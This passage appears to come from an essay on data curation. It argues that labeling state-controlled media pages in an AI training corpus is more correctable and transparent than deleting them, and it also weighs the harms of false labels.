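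By this standard, a publisher's name and country are neutral aids. "State Controlled" is harder to classify, since it summarizes evidence but will also make many readers suspicious. The objection is weaker against a documented statement such as "Monsanto employees helped write this review", because the sponsor had already influenced readers by hiding that fact. A label that condemns a viewpoint, such as "pro-Russian narrative", is more open to the objection because it could equally describe an honest writer's work.

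The American Library Association's *Labeling and Rating Systems Q&A* also opposes labels meant to restrict or discourage access. A developer who drops every page marked "controlled" from the training data uses the label as a restriction, although people can still read the pages elsewhere.

### Comparing a wrong label with a wrong deletion

If State Media Monitor reversed its rating of the US agency, a developer who had kept the pages could correct the labels on about 9 million of them by changing a few entries in a table. A developer who had deleted them would need another copy, which Voice of America might not be able to supply, since it only resumed posting on its main website in October 2026, after severe cuts. Readers and publishers can also challenge a label they can see, but they may never learn that an article is missing from a corpus.

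Falsely labeling an outlet as state media can do damage that quietly deleting its pages does not. The label can harm the reputation of journalists who worked independently, and other developers may copy it and never receive the correction. Some may delete the pages because of it. A false "independent" label makes propaganda look more trustworthy than it would with no label.
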